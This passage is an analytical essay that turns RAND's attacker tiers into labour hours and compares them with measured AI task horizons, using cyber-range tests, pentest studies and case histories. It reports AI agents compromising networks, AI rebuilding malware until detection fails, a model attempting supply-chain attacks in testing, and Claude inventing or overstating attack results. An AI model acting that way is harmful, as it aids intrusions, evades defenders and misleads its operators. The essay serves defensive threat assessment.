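| Tier | Person-months | Months in RAND's definition | Normal months, original COCOMO | Normal months, COCOMO II |
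|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 syndicate, shortest | 30 | 3 | 7 to 9 | 11 |
| OC3 syndicate, longest | 90 | 9 | 11 to 14 | 16 |
| OC4 | 1,200 | 12 | 24 to 37 | 38 |
| OC5, shortest | 24,000 | 24 | 63 to 115 | 100 |
| OC5, longest | 60,000 | 60 | 85 to 164 | 135 |

The formula doesn't suit OC1 and OC2. The top of OC2 is two person-months of work, and the original version of the formula spreads that work over more than three months, which would mean employing less than one full-time person.

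A software company would normally put three or four people on 30 person-months of work for seven to nine months. The smallest OC3 syndicate uses ten people for three months. This gap depends on how one reads "several months", and it nearly closes if the syndicate has nine months. RAND specifies a year for OC4, so its duration is not open to interpretation. A software project as large as an OC4 operation would normally employ 32 to 50 people for two to three years.

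Adding people can shorten a software project, but only up to a point. COCOMO II covers schedules down to 75% of the normal length, which takes 43% more labour. That 43% may be too low. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, found that in one dataset, projects reporting the tightest schedules typically used 62% more labour than the model predicts for a normal schedule. In another dataset, they typically used 94% more. OC4's year is only a third to a half of the normal length, well below COCOMO II's 75% limit. A rival model, SEER-SEM, treats any schedule shorter than its own optimum as impossible.

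### Easily divided work or wasted effort?

One explanation is that attack work is easier to divide than software development. COCOMO describes a single product whose parts all have to fit together. If OC4's labour went into ten separate projects of 120 person-months each, the original formula would give 12 to 15 months, close to RAND's year. Work on the shortest OC3 operation would have to be even more independent, because the formula would give nearly four months even if each of its ten people had a separate three-month project.

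Attack work probably has some of this independence, because an attacker may need only one of many possible routes into a network. People can explore different routes without making their results fit together, whereas a program usually fails if one of its main parts doesn't work. Once somebody gets in, though, the next steps may depend on what that person found, in which case the rest of the team can't start them early.

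Another explanation is that the tiers include a lot of effort that does little to advance the operation. The original formula, solved for effort, gives 62 to 135 person-months for a project that normally lasts 12 months, which is only 5 to 11% of OC4's 1,200. If attacks divide no better than software, most of the remaining labour would go on coordination, failed attempts, backup plans or waiting.

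SLIM, another commercial estimating model, implies that haste alone could waste most of the labour. In SLIM, the labour a project needs varies inversely with the fourth power of the time allowed. Under this much-disputed rule, a team given two years instead of one would need a sixteenth of the labour, so OC4's 1,200 person-months would fall to 75.

The mismatch may also come from RAND's numbers. Team sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 look like convenient round figures, and an agency can assign 100 people to an operation that 30 could have finished in the same time.

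COCOMO is not very accurate either. Yang and colleagues compared actual schedules with the model's estimates for 99 projects whose managers had reported a normal schedule. Only 14 took between 95 and 110% of the estimated time. Nineteen took less than 77%, and nine took more than 152%. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* acknowledges that the original model worked less and less well for business software and for newer ways of developing programs. Errors this large could explain much of the gap for a nine-month OC3 operation, but they are less likely to explain the gap for OC4, since most of the 99 projects came much closer to their estimates.

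What an AI developer should watch for depends on which explanation is right. If attack work divides easily, many copies of a model with a modest horizon could replace the team. If much of the effort is wasted, the useful work might still contain a long task that only a model with a long horizon could do.

### Ten professionals on one network

Evidence from security work is more direct. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. Each person worked separately for about ten hours, starting with a student's level of access. The researchers scored every valid flaw for technical complexity and severity.

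The ten people made 69 valid reports, covering 49 different flaws. Each person found about seven on average, so the ten together, working without coordination, found seven times as many flaws as a typical individual. Two of the flaws appeared in most people's reports, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Searching a large network for flaws therefore seems to divide well among workers, even if nobody assigns them parts.

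The same results also show how a team could waste effort. Every participant found at least one critical flaw that gave high-level control of a system. If an attacker needed only one such flaw, any one of the ten participants would have been enough, and the other 90 or so hours would have added nothing. Reaching a particular machine, however, might have required all ten participants.

Nobody had to combine these flaws into a single operation, so the study doesn't test what is probably the hardest part of an attack to divide among workers. The defenders also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

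### What several AI agents added

Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on the same network. Their system, ARTEMIS, has a supervising agent that hands out work to sub-agents, plus a separate component that checks the results. On average, about three sub-agents worked at once, with a peak of eight. Codex and CyAgent each use a single agent.

| Set-up | Model | Working time | Score | Professionals it outscored |
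|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several models | First 10 hours counted | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | First 10 hours counted | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | Under 20 minutes | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | Just under 2 hours | 19.4 | None |

With the same model, ARTEMIS's team of agents scored well above either single agent. But the single agents stopped early, so the team's advantage may have come mostly from working longer. ARTEMIS also kept notes, summarised its progress and then resumed with a cleared memory, which would help even one agent keep going. Switching from GPT-5 to a mixture of models also raised ARTEMIS's score by 42 points.

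The team had no clear advantage on Cybench's short, self-contained competition tasks. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them and CyAgent with GPT-5 solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. This result is consistent with the idea that short tasks can barely be divided among workers.

In further trials, ARTEMIS received hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each one at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was knowing where to look. More agents could help with that, and they could also follow up every lead at once, whereas one of the best human testers noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it.

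Handing out leads also had a drawback. The best professionals tended to explore further after finding a flaw, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. On one machine, it reported minor problems but missed a much more serious one that eight of the ten professionals found. It missed the flaw partly because it couldn't use the machine's graphical interface, so poor division of work was not the only cause.

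Attackers can divide work most easily when they have many targets. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that agents will make it profitable to attack thousands of organisations at once, even if most attempts fail. They have in mind a criminal who wants the largest total profit and doesn't care which victims it comes from, but RAND's OC4 team usually has to get into one particular organisation.

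### One agent on a 32-step attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, which it arranges as sequential chains. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires an attack of 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, or an average of 38 minutes a step.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the chain in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a second network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 later came close to completing "The Last Ones" on AISI's tests.

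A model needs high reliability at each step to get through a chain this long. If every step had the same independent chance of success, finishing 6 times in 10 would require 98.4% per step, and 3 times in 10 would require 96.3%. An agent can retry within a run, though, so its success rate on the first try at each step could be much lower.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) per run. It expects larger budgets to improve results further, especially for recent models. A larger budget lets an agent work longer and recover from more mistakes. This differs from adding agents, and it can help even when no steps in the chain can run in parallel.

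These long runs do suggest that the chain can be divided. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reused AISI's data, the agents condensed the record of their earlier work to continue. An agent working from a condensed record is much like a new worker with good notes. If it can still finish the chain, a series of agents could probably share the work, although they would have to work one at a time.

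Running separate copies of a model is an even simpler way to add labour. If the runs are independent, three runs of the weaker GPT-5.5 would have a 66% chance of at least one success, slightly better than a single run of Mythos Preview. Extra attempts carried no risk in AISI's simulation because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Running more copies of a model doesn't help if it fails every time. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported results from "Zero Energy", a better-protected network with no planned route through it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't interrupted. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took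 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

An OC2 attacker's $10,000 budget would pay for 59 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168 each, so labour is not the scarce resource there. The same money spent on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol might not produce a single success, because the task seems to require an ability that model lacks. AISI noted that the successful models combined what they had learned across different systems, which would be hard if separate workers each saw only one system.

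Zero Energy was still easier than a well-defended company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, there was no human security team, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Help Net Security gives no estimate of how long a person would need, so the results can't be placed on METR's scale.

### Teams of agents on long tasks

METR's original tasks involve no interaction with other agents, so a model's time horizon doesn't measure how well several copies would work together. A team of agents could complete longer projects than any member could alone if they divided the work well, but it could also do worse if they repeated one another's work or passed on mistakes.

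Researchers have started to use teams of agents on longer security tasks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a team built on Claude Opus 4.6 took over two simulated networks that nobody was defending. One of the networks had about 20 machines in seven sections. This shows that a team can coordinate well enough to finish such an attack. But AISI's results show that a single agent can sometimes finish an attack of roughly similar size, so the team may not have been necessary.

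OpenAI let GPT-6 Astra use a much larger team, of up to 64 sub-agents, in a test of original security research on a web browser, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Human experts supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas. The first success took 29 hours and was on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections.

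If all 64 sub-agents had worked for the full 29 hours, they would have put in 1,856 agent-hours, nearly a person's working year. This total doesn't mean that the task would take one worker a year. The agents might have tried 64 separate ideas, of which one worked, in which case one lucky agent could have succeeded alone. Or they might have built on one another's findings throughout, in which case the team might have done something that no single agent could.

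A fair comparison would give one agent and a team of agents the same model and the same total token budget. On "The Last Ones", for example, a tester could give a single agent 100 million tokens, or divide them among ten agents that share notes. A third group of ten agents without shared notes would show how much of any improvement came from having more attempts. The tester would then need to repeat the comparison on tasks that take people weeks, where the loss from dividing the work may be smaller but one early mistake can waste far more work.

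## How much of an operation's duration is work

The calculations so far have counted OC4's year as a full working year for each of its 100 people, but real operations can include long periods when most of the team has nothing to do. An analyst can allow for this by adding a third factor:

total labour = people × working hours in the period × active share

The active share is the fraction of those hours that an average team member spends on the operation. When the ERA study counted 14 months of SolarWinds as eight full-time weeks per person, it assumed an active share of 14%. The same share would cut OC4's labour from 200,000 person-hours to about 27,000.

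Having most of the team work only part of the year wouldn't necessarily shorten the longest chain of work. If ninety-nine people each joined for a few weeks and one planner worked all year, the limit for one person's chain would still be 2,000 hours.

### What fills the rest of the time

Attackers spend part of an operation waiting for the target to act. After the SolarWinds attackers hid their code in an Orion update, they had to wait for customers to install it.

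Staying unnoticed also takes time, but not always work. Kevin Mandia, then head of the security company FireEye, told senators in February 2021 that the malware stayed inactive for 11 days after installation so that defenders wouldn't connect its first signals with the update (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2022). Nobody had to work during those 11 days. But the malware also looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down, and somebody had to write and test that code.

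Failed attempts can take as much work as successful ones. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* describes a computer that the attackers apparently infected with one version of Stuxnet in June 2009 and another in April 2010. If the first version failed, the hours spent on it count toward the operation's total labour, but they are little help in estimating how long the successful task took.

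An operation's duration can also include time the attackers spend on other work. Mandia said the SolarWinds attackers hack for a living and had been running campaigns for decades, so they may well have worked on unrelated targets during the same 14 months.

### SolarWinds: where the 1,000 engineers came from

The figure of at least 1,000 engineers came from one witness, Microsoft's president Brad Smith. He told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that Microsoft had studied the attacks on individual customers and estimated how many there were and how much work each one took. Its threat hunters then judged how many people must have worked on the attacks. Smith said Microsoft had asked others about the figure, and nobody had suggested it was wrong.

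Microsoft guessed the headcount from traces of the attacks. Smith didn't say how long each engineer had worked, so nobody can convert the 1,000 people into hours. By then, the US government had identified about 100 companies and nine federal agencies as victims. A thousand engineers would be about nine per victim if they worked on all the victims at once. A much smaller team could have done the same work by attacking the victims in turn.

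The code hidden in Orion accounts for little of the estimated labour. A *60 Minutes* report quoted by Gruber (2021) put the code at 4,032 lines. Boehm's 1981 model, which can also estimate labour from program length, gives 10 to 19 person-months for that much code. Mandia said the attackers tested harmless code in October 2019 and had a working implant four to five months later, which would fit a team of two to five programmers. Stealthy code may take much longer to write than ordinary software, but even ten times the upper estimate would be about 32,000 hours, half the ERA study's total for the operation.

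Errata Security (2021), a security blog, argued that fewer than 100 skilled engineers took part in the attacks. It assumed that Microsoft had estimated how many Microsoft engineers would be needed to replicate them, and that replicating software takes about ten times as much effort as creating it. It gave the example of a scanning tool that took about six months to write but that code-analysis software estimates would cost several million dollars to replace.

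The tenfold ratio is only a rule of thumb, and the assumption about Microsoft doesn't fit the testimony well. Smith said Microsoft had asked how many people worked on the attack, not how many the company would need to repeat it. The threat hunters may still have judged the work by how much effort it would have taken them. The blog also points out that hackers try many things and follow up whatever works. Someone who reconstructs their exact route afterwards could easily mistake luck for planning and overestimate the effort.

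It isn't clear which attacks belong to the operation. About 30% of the victims weren't using SolarWinds software, and Mandia said that when the attackers didn't get in through that software, they most often did so by trying passwords, many of them probably stolen in earlier breaches. An estimate for the whole campaign therefore covers more work than an estimate for the Orion attack alone.

### Stuxnet: six months or five years

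Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) estimated that a core team of five to ten people developed Stuxnet over six months, which is 5,000 to 10,000 person-hours. The estimate leaves out testing, management, and the people who would have built a copy of the target's equipment and run the control servers. Schneier on Security, a blog by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, gives a similar figure of eight to ten people for six months, plus the cost of setting up a lab.

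Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, compared two parts of the code that attacked the plant's controllers. The two parts differed so much that he assumed separate groups had written them, and he inferred a team of at least six specialists. All of these analysts could examine the code, but they had to guess who wrote it and how long the work took.

Later evidence made the operation look much longer. In 2010, Symantec concluded that the attackers had been active for at least a year, because the oldest sample in its archive was from June 2009. It later found a version that operated between 2007 and 2009, with signs that this version or an earlier one was in use by 2005. The original six months is about a tenth of the time from 2005 to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010.

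A Symantec executive quoted in Security Affairs' *Stuxnet was dated 2005, Symantec discovered earlier version 0,5* said the attackers seemed to have tried a few things before finding one that worked. Estimates based on the 2010 code could easily miss that earlier work. Ten people working full-time from 2005 to 2010 would have put in 100,000 hours. The ERA study cites an estimate of ten engineers for two to three years, which falls between the extremes.

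### XZ Utils: a public record of elapsed time

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in October 2021, gradually became one of its maintainers, and put a backdoor into versions released in February and March 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second too long.

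The project's public records show when Jia Tan contributed over the 29 months, but not how many hours the work took. Jia Tan may have been one person or several, and nobody outside the operation knows how long they spent on the hidden code. Over that period, one person working five hours a week would have put in about 600 hours, and one working full-time about 4,800.

Much of the calendar time probably went into earning the existing maintainer's trust. Extra programmers could have written the backdoor sooner, but they couldn't have given a stranger a two-year record of dependable contributions. The operation's duration resembles that of OC5, but if one person did all the work, the labour falls between OC2 and OC3.

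The table compares the three cases. The ranges for labour are illustrative and depend on the assumptions in the last column.

| Case | People | Elapsed time | Person-hours | Observed | Guessed or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Fewer than 100 to at least 1,000 | 14 months from test code to discovery | 32,000 to 2.3 million | Malicious code, its dates, traces in victims' networks | Headcount; each person works between 8 full-time weeks and 14 months |
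| Stuxnet | 5 to 10 core developers | 6 months for development, or about 5 years from the first signs to discovery | 5,000 to 100,000 | Several versions of the code and some dates | Team size; full-time work for between 6 months and 5 years |
| XZ Utils | One persona, number of people unknown | 29 months | 600 to 4,800 for one person | Public contributions and their dates | One person working between 5 hours a week and full-time |

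The highest figure for SolarWinds is about 70 times the lowest, even though its timeline is fairly well known. The ratio is 20 for Stuxnet and 8 for XZ Utils, but the XZ Utils ratio is that small only because the calculation assumes a single person.

### Exploit-development times

Larger datasets don't depend on a few famous cases, but they measure only parts of an operation. The earlier figure of three weeks to develop an exploit comes from Ablon and Bogart's 2017 RAND study, which drew on more than 200 exploits for flaws that the software's makers didn't yet know about. The median development time was 22 days.

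That count starts only after somebody has found the flaw, and it measures calendar days, so the total of 120 hours holds only for one full-time worker. Two people working full-time would double the labour, and one person with other projects might put in far less. The figure also leaves out choosing a target, getting into its network, and finding and removing the data.

An attacker can also use the same exploit in many operations. Ablon and Bogart found that exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. If an agency spends 120 hours on an exploit and uses it in 20 operations, an analyst could count six hours toward each operation or all 120 toward the first.

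### How long intruders go undetected

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the best-known figures on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who typically get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant (2026) attributes most of the rise to these two groups. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed undetected for nearly 400 days.

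The time undetected runs until somebody notices the intruder, even if the intruder finished working earlier. An intruder who copies everything on the first day and leaves an unused backdoor may have the same recorded time of 14 days as a team that works in the network throughout. If the company improves its monitoring and finds the next such backdoor after two days, the recorded time falls by 12 days even though the intruder does just as much work.

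The figure also leaves out everything the attacker does before getting in. The SolarWinds attackers started testing code about five months before the first infected update went out. Zhang's time scale for attackers comes closer to an operation's full length because it includes preparation, but it doesn't measure labour either.

The waiting time in an attack can shrink without anyone working less. Often one criminal group breaks in and another uses the access. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a factor of at least 1,300. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which may add a little work.

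### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

When attackers use an AI company's model, the company can see their instructions, which victims can't. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort, mostly by choosing targets and approving important steps.

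Anthropic estimated those percentages from the pace, number and pattern of requests, and didn't measure how long people would have needed for the same work. If the percentages referred to human working hours, AI would have reduced the labour needed to between a tenth and a fifth, and OC4's 200,000 person-hours would become 20,000 to 40,000.

Two examples give actual times. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the low figures are paired with each other, and likewise the high figures, Claude worked 18 to 30 hours for every hour the operator spent. The operators' share of the time was then 3 to 5%, well below their 10 to 20% share of the whole effort. The time operators spent choosing targets and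 setting up the system may explain some of the difference.

As with OpenAI's agent-workdays, running time doesn't measure how much labour the attackers saved. Suppose a person would need ten hours to extract the data without AI. If supervising Claude takes 20 minutes, the attacker saves 97% of the labour. But Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. If the attacker has to spend another three hours checking Claude's results, the saving falls to 67%.

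Without AI, the group might never have attacked some of the 30 organisations. In those cases, AI added attacks but saved no human hours. The campaign's total labour is also unknown, partly because the group apparently passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

### Better records from 2026

The security company Gambit Security reported that one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands.

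These counts allow a rough estimate of human labour. If the attacker spent one to five minutes on each prompt, including reading the response, the total would be 18 to 91 hours. Seven weeks of full-time work would be 280 hours, so the attacker would have been working for 6 to 32% of that time. The time per prompt is an assumption, and the estimate leaves out anything the attacker did away from the AI, such as studying stolen files. Counts of prompts and sessions are still a much better starting point than a headcount guessed from the damage.

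The extent of the damage is disputed. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. Anthropic's response supports the account of how the attacker used AI more than the account of what was stolen.

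Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives several precise elapsed times. One criminal intrusion went from a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, attackers took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

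Neither time covers the whole operation. The three hours run from having the stolen token to gaining full control, and don't include getting the token. One operator in the same criminal network used an automated system to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. The work of building such a system could support dozens of three-hour break-ins.

The same investigation found that AI can also do the work of avoiding detection. An espionage actor that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group widely blamed for SolarWinds, used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it until it went undetected. Human operators stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. A long operation of this kind could involve constant activity but very little human labour, so its duration would be an even poorer guide to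 the number of people behind it.

### Only some operations leave evidence

These cases are known only because somebody noticed them, and longer operations give defenders more chances to notice. If defenders had a 0.5% chance of noticing each intrusion on any given day, they would catch about 10% of operations that last 20 days and 87% of those that last 400 days. Even if the two were equally common, the long ones would make up about nine-tenths of the known cases, and the typical operation would look longer than it is.

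Skill biases the evidence in the opposite direction. The most careful teams may stay hidden for years. If so, the known cases understate how long the best operations last. Kutscher notes that many companies keep logs for only 90 days. When they find an intruder who has been there for 400 days, they may have no record of how the attack began.

Records from AI companies have the same limitation. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but couldn't include attackers it hadn't caught or who used other companies' models. Investigators learned about the Mexican operation only after recovering material from the attacker's servers (Check Point, 2026), and a more careful attacker might have deleted that material.

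Wasted work is even harder to find. Mandiant's investigators spent more than 500,000 hours on incidents in 2025, but they mostly examine networks that attackers got into. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could see both the failed and the successful attempts. If five of the 30 attacks succeeded and all 30 took equal effort, five-sixths of the work went into failed attacks. An investigator called in by one of the five victims would have seen only a thirtieth of the campaign's total work.

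## How far the single-worker hour scale has been measured

An analyst who equates an attacker tier with 2,000 or 200,000 hours still has to place that figure on METR's scale. The longest horizon in METR's November 2026 results is about 40 hours, which is within the 24 to 56 hours an OC1 amateur works but below the figures for every other tier.

### The longest tasks so far

METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. None took more than about 30 hours, and the suite was soon too easy to measure new models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a measured 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Finding a model's upper limit requires tasks that the model fails, and Opus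 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

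The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America. On older tasks that had both estimates and timings, METR found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, while 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three. A task estimated at 40 hours could therefore take 10 hours or 160.

Models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An attacker also has to make judgements, such as whether to spend another week on a lead. So a 40-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers may overstate how much of an operation a model could manage alone.

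AISI has a suite closer to an attacker's work, because its tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 had completed five every time, and it also completed the sixth every time once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI normally keeps the limit because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. In February, before it tested these two models, AISI had estimated that 80% horizons were doubling every 4.7 months.

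Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks, with ten professional security experts taking part. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens raised the horizon by about as much as ten months of progress. An attacker with OC4's $10 million would have little reason to use only 10 million tokens.

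### The distance to the converted tiers

The table shows how long models would take to go from a 40-hour horizon to three of the converted figures if each published doubling rate continued. These times are calculated from the rates and are not forecasts.

| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each (METR) | At 4.7 months each (AISI) | At 5.7 months each (Lyptus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
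| 2,000 hours (OC4, longest chain for one person) | 5.6 | 20 months | 27 months | 32 months |
| 200,000 hours (OC4, total labour) | 12.3 | 44 months | 58 months | 70 months |
| 4 million hours (OC5, lowest total labour) | 16.6 | 60 months | 78 months | 95 months |

All three columns start from METR's 40 hours, because the published cyber horizons are for older models. At METR's rate, counting OC4's total labour rather than its longest chain makes a difference of 24 months.

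The table is also accurate only if each doubling of task time adds the same difficulty. But Nguyen and Fithian fitted a difficulty curve to the results of 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's straight line by all 12 of their measures.

A model can cross a flat stretch of the curve with little improvement, but a steep stretch could take years. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly straight line to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. If every doubling between 40 and 2,000 hours needed twice the usual progress, the 20 months would become 41. If half of the doublings needed almost no progress, the time would fall to about 10 months.

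### Whose hour it is

RAND describes OC4's staff as experienced in several professions and OC5's as years ahead of the public state of the art. METR's baseliners are skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those who attempted the cybersecurity tasks had less experience than those who attempted the software tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the sample as far too small and biased towards METR's own peers.

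Baseliners also start without knowing the project, so METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take.

An hour of a RAND specialist's work equals more than an hour on METR's scale because of differences in skill and context. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. If the tenfold figure applied to OC4's specialists, a 2,000-hour chain of their work would be 20,000 hours on METR's scale, and a model would need another 12 months to reach it at METR's rate.

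OC5 may have no suitable multiplier, because a baseliner might never finish a task that depends on unpublished expertise, however long they had. METR counts only successful attempts, so it would have no recorded human time for the task and would have to estimate one.

An hour on METR's scale may mean something different for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger baseliners may have attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check. Suppose an average baseliner would need 20 hours for a task, but the person METR timed was unusually good and finished in 10. METR would then count it as a 10-hour task, while the times for short tasks would still reflect average baseliners. If this happened across the harder tasks, horizons measured in an average baseliner's hours would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

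### How far the horizons could be off

ErnestScribbler calculated a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would change a 40-hour horizon to 17 or 92 hours and shift every date in the METR column by about four months.

In METR's own checks in March 2026, fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Excluding tasks that are publicly available online cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, although Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them.

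Errors in task lengths probably also make the leading horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have been overestimated. METR's rough correction would shorten the leading horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Counting baseliners' failed attempts would lengthen them. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

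Each of these errors would shift the dates by a few months, much less than the 24 months between the two figures for OC4. A change in the kind of work can shift the dates as much as the choice between those figures. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, equivalent to 19 to 24 months of progress. These results came from 2025 models, but an attacker may well need that skill, as ARTEMIS did on the university network.

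### When a 5% chance of theft is the limit

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that reliable work would need 95% or 99%. This is a sensible concern for someone who wants to depend on a model, but a defender has to worry about much lower success rates. If a company will accept at most a 5% chance that an attack on its model weights succeeds, it needs to know how long a task must be for the AI's success rate to fall to 5%.

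Toby Ord's constant-failure-rate model gives a simple answer, because the success rate halves every time the task grows by one 50% horizon:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and p is the chance of success. Setting p to 1/20 gives t = h × log₂ 20, or about 4.3 times the 50% horizon. For a 40-hour horizon, that is 173 hours, which is within the range of total labour for an OC2 attacker.

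Ord's model has had mixed results since then. It implies that an 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes therefore implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports 27 minutes. The prediction was much closer for Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours. METR's chart shows about 4 hours.

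METR's methods may explain some of the error for Opus 4.5. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had generally made 80% horizons too short. Its curve is also sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours from a 50% horizon of 9 hours.

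Results from mathematics also provide some support. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied a constant-failure-rate curve and METR's logistic curve to a public collection of math problems solved by programming. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of a similar order of magnitude.

At 5%, the choice of curve matters much more. The table compares Ord's curve with METR's logistic curve and with a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis and allows the failure rate to fall as a task goes on. METR found that the Weibull curve predicted results about as well as the logistic one. The Weibull and logistic curves in the table pass through each AI model's published 50% and 80% horizons, while Ord's uses only the 50% horizon.

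| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Published 50% horizon | 4.8 hours | 16 hours |
| Published 80% horizon | 27 minutes | 4 hours |
| 5% horizon, constant failure rate | 21 hours | 69 hours |
| 5% horizon, Weibull | 103 hours | 96 hours |
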